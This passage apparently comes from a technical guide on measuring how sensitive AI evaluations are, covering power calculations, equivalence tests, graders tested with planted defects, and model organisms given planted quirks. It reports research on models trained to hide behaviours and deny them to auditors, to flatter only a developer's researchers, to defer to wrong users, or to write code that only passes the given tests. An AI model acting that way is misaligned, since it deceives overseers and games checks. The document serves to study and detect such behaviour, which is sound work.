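The next check is whether the record contains enough data. In the running example, flattery rises from 3 to 5, which raises grader A's average by 0.2 points and grader B's by 1.0. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points under either grader and each month's average rests on 100 independent answers. The *standard error* of the difference between two months, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces, is

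0.8 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.113 points.

In a conventional test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of that threshold half the time by chance. For the observed difference to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 0.32 points here.

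*Power* is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. Grader A's shift of 0.2 points is 1.77 standard errors, which gives a power of about 42%. If the operator compared the two months, they would be more likely to miss the real rise in flattery than to detect it.

The minimum detectable effect in points is the same for both graders. To convert it into units of behaviour, divide it by the slope.

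| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in average score | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Power to detect this shift | 42% | over 99% |
| Minimum detectable effect, in points | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Slope | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum detectable effect, in units of flattery | 3.2 | 0.63 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one unit with grader A, the operator would need about 1,000 answers a month.

The last step requires an estimate of the slope, for instance from answers in which someone has changed the flattery by a known amount. Without that estimate, the calculation can be badly misleading when most answers get the same score, because the standard deviation is then small and so is the minimum detectable effect in points. For the grader that always gives a 4, the minimum detectable effect is zero points, although that grader cannot detect any change in behaviour.

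Several features of the record can change the result:

- **Repeated prompts.** If the system answers the same prompts every month, the operator can subtract each prompt's earlier score from its later one, which removes stable differences between prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two months' scores, the standard error falls to 0.08 and grader A's power rises to 71%.
- **Repeated runs.** Running 10 prompts 10 times each does not give as much information about behaviour in general as running 100 different prompts. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models questions about moral dilemmas, for a total of 1.35 million trials. The margins of error nevertheless rest on the number of dilemmas, which was at most 18 for any comparison.
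- **Slow change.** If flattery rises from 3 to 5 in ten equal monthly steps, grader B's average goes up by only 0.1 points a month. Each comparison of neighbouring months has a power of about 14%, but a comparison of the first and last months would almost certainly detect the rise.

The operator should calculate power for the smallest change that would matter, not for the change observed. Farach and colleagues used the observed difference to calculate power for a non-significant survey result in their experiment, and obtained 0.35. That figure adds little to the p-value, because a small observed difference produces both a high p-value and low calculated power. It does not show whether the survey could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

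### Showing that scores stayed the same

A difference between two averages may be non-significant only because there is too little data, so non-significance is not evidence that the averages are equal. An *equivalence test* can provide such evidence. The operator first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a rise or a fall of that size. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the two averages are equivalent within the margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

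With a standard error of 0.113, that interval extends 0.19 points on either side of the observed difference. An operator with 100 answers a month therefore cannot show equivalence within 0.1 points, even if the two averages are identical.

Rao and Callison-Burch used this method to compare the accuracy of Jev with that of three language-model graders on nine datasets. Of the 27 comparisons, 8 showed a significant difference, 8 showed equivalence within 5 percentage points, and 11 showed neither. If they had treated every non-significant result as "no difference", they would have counted 19 comparisons as showing no difference, instead of 8.

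Setting the margin requires judging how much change would harm users, so whoever is responsible for the system's effects should choose it before seeing the scores. Otherwise, a developer who wants to show stability can widen the margin until the scores count as stable. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that they chose their 5-point margin after the fact and that it is lenient where accuracy is low. On the learners' essays, for example, it is more than a third of Jev's 13.4% accuracy. They also list the smallest margin that each comparison would support, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

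Even a well-run equivalence test can give false reassurance about behaviour. Grader A's average rises by 0.2 points when flattery rises from 3 to 5. If the operator set a margin of 0.3 points, the test would be correct to find the scores equivalent, although flattery had risen by a fifth of its range. Collecting more data raises the chance of this result from about 22% with 100 answers a month to about 87% with 1,000.

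The operator can fix this by setting the margin in units of behaviour and multiplying it by each grader's slope. If the operator will accept a change of at most one unit of flattery, the margin is 0.5 points for grader B but only 0.1 for grader A. If flattery has not changed at all, an 80% chance of showing equivalence then requires about 44 answers a month with grader B and about 1,100 with grader A.

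### Changes that an average hides

Even when an average is known precisely, opposite changes can cancel out within it. Mehrabi and colleagues measured how much higher their graders scored English texts than texts in languages with little training data. When the graders' instructions were in the language of the text, the overall gap was only 0.009 points, but the gap by task was +0.67 for translation, +0.09 for summaries, −0.26 for question answering and −0.47 for mathematics. Separate averages for each task or group of users would show such differences, though each would be based on fewer answers.

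Individual answers can also change while their average barely moves. Huang asked GPT-5.6-Luna the same questions again after 3 to 14 days. The model gave a different answer in 14% of the 5,251 usable cases, but its average stance moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. The different answers don't necessarily mean that the model had changed, because the sampling settings allowed its answers to vary at random. To tell whether it had changed, an operator would need to know how often answers differ between two runs on the same day.

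A single score can also hide changes in its components. Huang mainly studied *yes-no bias*. If a model answers yes when asked whether it approves of an action, it should answer no when asked whether it opposes the action. The usual check compares how often the model favours the action under the two wordings. A difference near zero does not necessarily mean there is no bias, because several influences contribute to it. These include a pull towards the word "yes" or "no", a pull towards the option that comes first, and a pull towards the affirmative verdict itself, which Huang isolated by replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B.

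As GPT-5.6-Luna's reasoning effort rose across three levels, its overall difference barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22. Anyone who followed only the overall difference would have missed that more reasoning roughly halved one of its components. These scores compare settings rather than months, but a monthly record could hide a change in the same way.

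The size of that component depends on how the questions are worded. When Huang reversed the questions in a different way, the pull towards the affirmative verdict without reasoning was about 0.13 instead of 0.42, and its confidence interval included zero. The overall difference was −0.35 instead of −0.08. Huang did not run this check on Luna with reasoning, so it is unclear whether the fall from 0.42 to 0.22 would appear with the other wording.

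The choice of test questions can also hide a bias. If a model has a firm view on a dilemma, it gives the same verdict under either wording, so even a strong bias doesn't show. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its near-zero difference is good evidence that the wording had little influence. Gemini 3 Flash also had a near-zero difference, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. According to Huang's model of its answers, this result came from two large biases in opposite directions, which the other dilemmas could barely reveal.

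## Tests with defects planted in the answers

An operator cannot work out a grader's slope from past scores, because nobody knows how much the behaviour behind them changed. The operator can instead make a change of known size. A *planted defect* is a known fault that a tester puts into an answer to see whether the grader's score changes.

### From planted faults to a slope

A full test has six steps:

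1. Collect answers that do not already have the fault.
2. Insert a fault of a known kind and size into each answer and leave the rest alone.
3. Show both versions to people who do not know which one is altered, and keep only the pairs in which they find the altered version worse.
4. Have the grader score the two versions in separate calls, with the usual rubric and prompt and no hint that either version contains a planted fault.
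5. Repeat this with the fault at several sizes.
6. Fit a line to the scores. Its slope is the grader's sensitivity.

In the running example, a tester edits plain answers to create versions with flattery levels of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Here the added flattery should raise the score, not lower it.

| Planted flattery | Grader A's average | Grader B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
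| 4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The four levels lie −3, −1, 1 and 3 units from their average, and grader A's scores lie −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 points from theirs. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of each pair of distances, which is 2, divided by the sum of the levels' squared distances, which is 20. That is 0.1 points per unit of flattery for grader A, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for grader B.

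Real averages are noisy, so the slope needs a margin of error. With 100 answers at each level and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of the slope is 0.8 / √(100 × 20) = 0.018. The 95% confidence interval for grader A's slope is therefore 0.065 to 0.135. The grader's minimum detectable effect with 100 answers a month, estimated at 3.2 units of flattery, could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 4.9. Using the same original answers at every level narrows the interval, because stable differences between answers cancel.

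The slope is only as accurate as the planted sizes. Suppose readers perceive level 6 as only 4, and the other levels shrink in proportion. Grader A's rise of 0.6 points then covers 4 units of flattery instead of 6, and its slope is 0.15 instead of 0.1.

A single slope can also hide a ceiling in a grader's scores. Suppose grader C scores 1 + z, up to a maximum of 6. Its averages at the four levels are 1, 3, 5 and 6, and its fitted slope is 0.85, the steepest of the three graders. But it gives a 6 to every answer with flattery of 5 or more, so it can't detect increases above that level. The tester should therefore plant faults close to the system's present level and check the individual averages as well as the slope.

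Some studies report a rank correlation instead. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) tests a model that rates how well software has traced power lines in drone photographs. It measures sensitivity as the rank correlation between the severity of damage to the image and the average drop in score. A correlation near 1 means scores fall consistently as damage increases, but it does not show how far they fall. Graders A and B would both get a correlation of 1.

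A slope measured for one kind of fault may not apply to another. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) compared quality scores for software with subtle, normal and heavy faults. All seven models tested penalised documentation faults more than code faults, and their scores separated the three severities more clearly for documentation faults.

### The precedent in software testing

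Programmers have checked their tests in a similar way for half a century. In *mutation testing*, they insert small bugs into a program and run the tests on each faulty copy, or *mutant*. If the tests detect the bug, they "kill" the mutant; otherwise it "survives". The share of mutants killed is the *mutation score* or *kill ratio*. A program may pass all its tests because it is correct or because the tests check very little. Surviving mutants are evidence that the tests are weak.

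*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to graders that compare a diagram of a software system with a written description. It used 11 kinds of mutation, such as removing one of the diagram's concepts. A mutant counted as killed only if the grader listed a problem that closely matched the planted one. Delcourt and colleagues point out that the original diagrams need to be reasonably good, because removing a superfluous concept would improve a diagram.

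The kill ratios largely agreed with a manual assessment about which of six grader set-ups were better. In that assessment, experts examined 428 problems that the graders had reported in unaltered diagrams. Two experts labelled each problem, and they initially agreed in only 65% of cases, so the comparison is useful but not a firm standard.

### Confirming that the altered answer is worse

Testers often use a language model to write the defects, and some of its edits do not have the intended effect. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to check 288 edits meant to make scientific claims go further beyond their evidence. A majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 of them, but for only 26 of the 45 edits meant to turn a single observation into a general property. Without this check, a grader that correctly ignored a failed edit would have looked insensitive.

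Edits meant to be harmless can fail too, by changing what a sentence claims. The model padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. Annotators judged by majority vote that 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences had changed how far the claim went. Asking the model to avoid such phrases did not work, but an automatic filter reduced the share to 10.9%.

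### Why the clean version needs a score too

A grader that flags every record will catch every planted fault. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested graders on records from a simulated customer-service desk, where an AI agent looks up orders and issues refunds through software tools. The planted faults included issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 99% of the faulty records, but it also flagged all the clean ones.

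*Paired discrimination* corrects for this. It is the share of faulty versions that a grader flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. For the Llama model it was −0.01, so the 99% was not evidence that the model detected the defects.

The clean versions also show when the grader cannot see a fault. Four types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. When it received the full record and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean records. If an agent began skipping checks but kept sending the same replies, the scores from a grader that read only the replies would not change.

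*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) found the same problem in medicine. Ghafouri took correct records of agents looking up patient data and placing orders in a simulated hospital system, and planted one error in each of 416 copies. Six graders that read only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records, and their paired discrimination was about zero. When they read the full record, it averaged 0.75. Discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for errors such as a wrong patient, dose or unit, but only 0.45 when the agent misreported a clinical value.

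A grader can detect a fault and still pass the answer. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which a grader had called a faulty record safe. In nine of them, the grader wrote in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the patient's data. An operator who stored only the scores would not know that the grader had noticed the contradiction.

### An early large study

The best-known early test of this kind is FBI ("Find Blind spots"), which Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues introduced in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024). They started with 500 prompts and GPT-4-Turbo's answers to them. The same model then inserted faults of 22 types, such as misspellings, wrong numbers, missing facts and calculation errors. It sometimes described a fault without inserting it, and students reviewed the results. The final set had 2,400 altered answers, including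 516 controls with harmless changes. Even the best of five graders, using the best prompts, missed more than half the drops in quality on average.

With GPT-4-Turbo as grader, a detailed rubric seemed to make matters worse. The table shows how often its score changed after an edit.

| Kind of edit | Plain prompt | Prompt with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in long-form writing | 43% | 15% |
| Fault in factual answers | 46% | 27% |
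| Fault in following instructions | 43% | 20% |
| Fault in reasoning | 75% | 67% |
| Harmless edit | 29% | 4% |

With the plain prompt, scores often changed even when the edit was harmless (last row), so many of the changes after a real fault may have been noise. Subtracting the rate of change after harmless edits from the rate after real faults leaves 14, 17, 14 and 46 points for the plain prompt, and 11, 23, 16 and 63 for the rubric. By this measure, the rubric did better on three of the four kinds of task, but the comparison is approximate because the harmless edits form a single pool across all tasks. The rubric also allowed only three scores, which makes small changes less likely to show. Widening the range to five helped slightly.

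A strict grader can look sensitive to defects because it marks down most answers, whether or not they are faulty. When Llama-3-70B received a correct answer for comparison, it gave full marks to at most 5% of faulty answers in any category, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless versions.

### Testing tools from 2026

Newer tools let operators run such tests on their own graders. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, report four measures:

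- **Accuracy** is how often the grader's verdict matches the known correct one.
- **Repeat flip rate** is how often the verdict changes when the grader receives the same material again.
- **Invariant flip rate** is how often the verdict changes by more than a permitted amount after a harmless edit.
- **Degradation detection rate** is how often the score moves in the expected direction after a planted fault.

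They tested three graders on conversations from MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10, and on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, marked correct or incorrect. Two models wrote the edits. Where the results differed between the two, the table gives the range.

| Test set and grader | Accuracy | Repeat flips | Invariant flips | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54–56% | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
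| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65–69% |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 50–51% | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

On the mathematics problems, Gemma was right about 90% of the time and almost never changed its verdict, yet it missed nine out of ten planted faults. The two-valued verdict may explain some of the misses, because a fault shows only if it is serious enough to turn "correct" into "incorrect". MAWILE also uses a second model rather than people to confirm that each fault is real, so some of the misses may be edits that failed to introduce a fault.

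Hassell and colleagues planted no faults in a third test set, where the grader picks the better of two answers. Making the better answer slightly worse may not change the grader's choice, so an operator who tracks only these preferences has a less direct way to measure sensitivity.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool from the research organisation RAND. The researchers used it to rewrite answers from two safety benchmarks so that the correct verdict was reversed. On average, four graders gave the new correct verdict in 50% of cases on one benchmark and 63% on the other. They did better on records of AI agents' actions that had been edited to include rule violations. Three of the graders tested caught 14 of 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

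These samples are too small to rank the graders. The 95% confidence intervals are about 62% to 98% for 14 out of 16 and 41% to 89% for 11 out of 16. Reviewers also had to change 14 of the 16 agent records by hand, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training limited the violations it would write.

The harness can also produce material at every level of a scale, which comes closer to a severity test. On essays written to deserve scores from 1 to 6, the graders' scores correlated with the intended scores at 0.90 to 0.96. The concordance coefficient, which also falls if a grader compresses or shifts the scale, was between 0.838 and 0.955. These results look far better than the slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 that Rao and Callison-Burch found on real learners' essays. However, one model wrote the essays and another confirmed their level, so the essays may be unusually clear examples of each score.

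*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) planted five types of fault in answers at two severities. For example, it cut the last 30% or 60% of an answer's sentences. A small Qwen model then chose between the damaged answer and the original. Excluding ties, it picked the original 83.5% of the time in Hindi but only 66% in Swahili. These results pool the two severities, so they don't show whether larger faults were easier to detect. Each language also had only ten original answers.

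### Testing whether performance falls as noise increases

In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) turned the severity test into a formal procedure for deciding whether to trust a model with a task. They gave GPT-5-mini 20 solved examples and asked it to predict a category or number from a row of data, or the sentiment of a text. They then added noise in steps, with five repetitions at each level. They added random amounts to the numbers in the tables, and dropped words and introduced typos in the texts.

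For each dataset they fitted the line

P = β₀ + β₁n + error,

where P is the model's performance and n is the noise level. Performance means accuracy for categories and R², the share of variance explained, for numbers. The null hypothesis is that β₁ is zero or positive, and the alternative is that it is negative. The test statistic t is the estimated slope divided by its standard error. Deterioration is significant if t is so far below zero that a value this low would occur less than 5% of the time with a true slope of zero. The test is one-sided because noise should only make performance worse.

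| Task | Datasets | Significant deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Categories from tables | 138 | 49 (35.5%) |
| Numbers from tables | 21 | 5 (23.8%) |
| Sentiment of texts | 4 | 4 (100%) |

The text slopes ranged from −0.21 for film reviews in the IMDB dataset to −0.42 for SST-2, another sentiment dataset. Noise severity ran from 0 to 1, so the fitted lines imply that accuracy fell by 21 to 42 percentage points between no noise and maximum noise.

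Some of the 49 datasets counted as sensitive may be false positives. Khomiakov and Frellsen added two kinds of noise to the tables, one independent for each column and one that preserved correlations between columns. They counted a dataset as sensitive if either kind significantly worsened performance, but only 32 of the 49 met this criterion with both kinds. Two tests at the 5% level could flag up to 10% of datasets by chance, or about 14 of 138, even if noise never affected performance.

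The results on the other 89 datasets do not prove that the model ignored its input. The test may have lacked power, the model may already have been close to guessing, or the answer may have depended on columns without noise. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorised associations. In a follow-up on clean data, median accuracy was 0.618 on the insensitive datasets and 0.691 on the sensitive ones, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

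The noise test measures grading only indirectly. It can show that a model uses its input, which any grader has to do, but not that its scores follow the quality of an answer. Noise makes the model's task harder, so its accuracy should fall. A planted fault instead makes an answer worse, so a good grader should become *more* accurate at telling the faulty answer from the original as the fault grows.

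The slope test also checks only whether the slope differs from zero in the right direction. With 100 answers at each level, grader A's slope of 0.1 is 5.6 standard errors from zero, so grader A would easily pass a version of the test for rising scores. But an operator using grader A would still need about 1,000 answers a month to detect a one-unit rise in flattery. For monitoring, the operator needs to know the size of the slope and its confidence interval, as well as whether it is significant.

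### Controls in which nothing should change

A *negative control* is a comparison in which nothing relevant differs, so any reported difference is an error. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave graders two identical answers and asked which was better. They call a preference between the two *dark current*, after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness.

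In the main test, two Qwen models compared identical answers to 102 prompts, once with a neutral judging prompt and once with a strict one that made them more willing to declare a tie. Each of the four combinations of model and judging prompt produced 0 false preferences in 102 comparisons, which puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at 2.9%.

The models then compared answers that the benchmark rated better with answers it rated worse. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 168 of 204 comparisons with the neutral prompt, but in only 120 with the strict one. Ties rose from 1 to 67. Both prompts had passed the negative control perfectly, but a grader that always declared a tie would have done the same.

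An earlier experiment shows that making a model's comparisons steadier can also make them less sensitive. Qwen2.5-32B compared differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements. With the neutral prompt, it preferred one answer 25.8% of the time, and the strict prompt reduced this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the strict prompt also cut correct choices from 94% to 50%. An operator who selected prompts for steadiness would have chosen the strict one.

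Chen and colleagues found the same combination in a model that graded single claims. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 97.9% of harmless edits but changed it after only 9.3% of edits that made a claim go further beyond its evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most responsive of the seven graders, kept its verdict after 91.7% of harmless edits and changed it after 56.1% of edits that made a claim go further beyond its evidence.

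A model can pass both kinds of test on average and still do poorly on one type of prompt. On a further 485 prompts, another Qwen model produced no false preferences between identical answers with either judging prompt. With the strict judging prompt, it chose the better answer in 773 of 970 comparisons, enough to pass the threshold Usami and colleagues had set. But on prompts with precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons.

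### How well planted faults represent real change

Planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones. In some of the faults planted in the customer-service test, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply still stated the correct one. This mismatch gave an extra clue to a grader that read the full record. A real agent that Mohammadi tested stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 cases, so this clue would have been missing.

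A grader's failure to catch a planted fault is more conclusive than its success. A grader that misses a blatant fault will probably miss a subtle version of it, while catching a tenfold overdose is only weak evidence that it would catch small dosing errors. But a planted fault can be harder to detect than a natural one. A system that becomes more flattering may flatter in its opening, tone and conclusion, whereas a tester may add only one flattering sentence.

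Some evidence suggests that planted faults can be realistic. *Test vs Mutant* (2026), a work on software testing, notes that bugs written by language models often break the same tests as real ones. In the medical study, the most common problems in unaltered records were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions reported as done but never submitted, all of which were among the planted types. However, Ghafouri planted only single errors and left natural errors for future work.

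The list of faults may also omit the change that occurs. None of the 22 types in FBI is flattery, for example, so a perfect result would not show that a grader can detect flattery. Detection rates can differ greatly between types. In an audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with MAWILE, the grader missed every planted formatting violation but caught many other faults. An average detection rate therefore depends on how many faults of each type the tester included.

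Choosing defect types from past complaints and incidents makes the list more relevant, but the list cannot cover problems that nobody has seen yet. The operator should report a separate slope for each type and claim sensitivity only to the types tested.

A third problem arises if the model that writes the faults shares the grader's blind spots, because it may never produce the kinds of fault that the grader would miss. If another model checks the faults, it may reject subtle ones because it cannot detect them, leaving a set that is too easy. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using three different model families to write, check and grade the edits, in addition to the annotators' check.

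The detection rate depends on the choice of fault writer. In MAWILE, switching between two writers changed the detection rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but changed the rate of flips after harmless edits by only 0.5 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on mathematics, the detection rate was 48.6% with one writer and 67.6% with the other. These results do not establish that blind spots shared by writer and grader caused the difference, because no grader came from the same family as either writer.

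Adding more graders does not remove the problem either. Ghafouri found that the best single grader had a paired discrimination of 0.81, and that combining six graders raised it only to about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped. Adding a rule-based checker that looked for specific errors in the full record helped more. A majority of the graders caught 87% of the planted faults and the checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%.

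Planted defects also bypass the test situations, because the tester supplies the answers that the system would normally give. Even a steep slope therefore does not show whether those situations would bring out the behaviour. A tester can examine that only by planting a tendency in the model itself.

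## Tests with behaviour planted in the model

A *planted behaviour* is a known tendency that a tester gives a model to check whether the whole evaluation detects it. The test situations have to bring the tendency out, the grader has to detect it in the resulting conversations, and the summary figure has to change. Planting defects in finished answers tests only the grader.

In the earlier example, a system flatters people late in long, friendly conversations but is tested only with single factual questions. Grader B would pass a planted-defect test. But if a tester planted this tendency in the system, grader B's average would not change, which would show that the questions were unsuitable.

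Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted property a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species. The quickest way to make one is with a *system prompt*, which is instructions given to the model before the conversation starts. This works even on models whose internals the tester can't change, and the tester can remove the property by deleting the prompt. The other way is to train the model, which changes its weights so that the property persists without instructions. Training is slower and can have side effects, but it more closely resembles how a developer's update changes a model.

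### Ten prompted quirks

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that builds an evaluation from a description of a behaviour. One model writes scenarios and conducts the conversations, playing the user and any software tools. A grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The summary figure is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

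To test the tool, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, one at a time. For each quirk they ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. They hid the quirk's instructions from both the model conducting the conversations and the grader. The summary figure separated the two versions for nine of the ten. The table shows approximate results for four quirks, from Anthropic's summary of the work.

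| Quirk | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the dignity of inanimate objects | near 0% | 68–72% |
| Defers to users who are wrong | about 0% | 43–45% |
| Writes code that only passes the given tests | about 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (evaluation given example transcripts) | about 65% | about 57% |

Self-promotion was the exception. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the evaluation's result of no gap was correct. But its sensitivity to self-promotion remained untested, because the prompt had produced no change to detect. A prompt that forbade self-promotion would be a better test, because the rate had plenty of room to fall.

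The scores alone can't show which of these two explanations accounts for a missing gap. The tester needs independent evidence that the planting worked, such as transcripts rated by people who don't know which model produced them.

Gupta and colleagues also showed that an evaluation can lose sensitivity while its grader stays the same. They kept the scenarios and the grader fixed and had four different models conduct the conversations. One quirk made the altered model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The altered model's average score was about 6 points above the ordinary model's with most of the conducting models, but only 1 point above with GPT-5. An operator who switched to GPT-5 could therefore miss a change that the evaluation would have caught before the switch. Re-scoring old answers would not reveal the problem, because the loss happens in the conversations, before grading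 begins.

The threshold of 7 can hide a change too. If a tendency raised every conversation's score from 3 to 6, the share scoring at least 7 would stay at zero, but the average score, which Bloom can also report, would double.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each model to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, deference to users and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and others from documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour. This gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

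Before the main experiment, the researchers gave each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour planted in it. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did, so a later failure to find it could not simply mean that the training had failed.

An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Averaged over different sets of investigative tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviours from documents, then learned not to confess by imitating clean answers. The hardest had learned from demonstrations, and their second stage of training had also penalised confessions. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a detection rate depends on how the tester planted a behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.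 Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on several kinds of trained model, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

These rates don't apply directly to routine monitoring. The investigator had to work out an unknown behaviour, whereas a monthly flattery evaluation looks for one its operator has already specified. The failures are still informative. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat alone. When one tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

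Ready-made scenarios made some planted behaviours easier to identify and others harder. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, an auditing tool whose default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With the transcripts, the investigator identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. In other cases, the investigator misread the evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

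### Finding the detection limit

The prompted quirks applied to every conversation, whereas a real change may affect only a few. To find out how rare a behaviour the evaluation can detect, the tester can use the altered system in a randomly chosen 1%, 5% or 20% of conversations and the ordinary system in the rest. The *detection limit* is the smallest share of altered conversations that the evaluation detects with a stated probability, here 80%. It is the minimum detectable effect of the evaluation as a whole.

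Suppose the evaluation flags a share f of the ordinary system's conversations and a share h of the altered system's. If a share d of the conversations comes from the altered system, the expected share flagged is

f + d(h − f).

The table assumes that f is 2% and h is 70%. The tester compares 500 mixed conversations with 500 ordinary ones.

| Share from the altered system | Expected share flagged | Probability of detection |
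|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5% (false alarms) |
| 1% | 2.7% | about 11% |
| 5% | 5.4% | about 80% |
| 20% | 15.6% | over 99% |

The detection limit is therefore about 5%. To detect the behaviour with the same probability when it occurs in 1% of conversations, the operator would need about 7,700 conversations in each group. With only 50 in each group, as in a single run of the Bloom test, the evaluation would miss the behaviour between a third and a half of the time even when it occurs in 20% of conversations, depending on the statistical test.

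The limit also depends on how well the conversations bring out the behaviour. If a new conducting model lowered h from 70% to 20%, the limit with 500 conversations would rise from about 5% to about 18%, even if the grader scored every conversation correctly.

The tester can grade one pool of conversations from each system, then repeatedly draw samples with the desired mix and count how often the comparison finds a difference. This avoids running new conversations for each share. *CleanScore* (2026) used a similar method to test an audit of whether models do better on the public form of benchmark questions. It planted an advantage of a stated size in a random share of the questions that had shown no advantage, and counted how often the audit detected it. With nothing planted, the audit raised a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time.

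Such simulations are safer than a formula alone. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) found that a normal approximation, the kind of formula used for the table above, gave estimates that were only 54% to 86% of the data needed for the paper's audits.

Detection limits can be surprisingly high. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examined an audit that looks for kinds of question on which a model makes more errors. The simulated model made errors on 40% of ordinary questions. The audit confirmed a planted problem 80% of the time only when the error rate on the affected questions was 36 to 37 percentage points higher, or 46 to 47 points higher with the set-up for the LongBench benchmark. This audit could easily find nothing even if the difference were 20 points.

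### Planting a weaker tendency

Mixing conversations from two systems imitates a strong tendency that appears in only some conversations. A real change might instead make every answer slightly more flattering. To imitate that, the tester has to control how strong the tendency is.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, did this by changing a model's internal activations while it wrote. They measured how the strength of the intervention affected a trait, then used that curve to request levels of the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. When they requested sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from Qwen3-8B, its answers to new questions averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. However, a language-model grader defined the scale. If that grader barely detected a subtle kind of sycophancy, the levels would be wrong in the same way, so they would not be a reliable check on that grader.

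Partly undoing the training that planted a behaviour has less predictable effects. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to show demographic biases in answers to medical questions, then moved one model's weights back towards the original. With 80% of the weight change left, the model was biased about as often as before. The rate fell below the acceptable level only when 60% or less remained. A tester who assumed that 80% of the weight change meant 80% of the bias would underestimate the bias.

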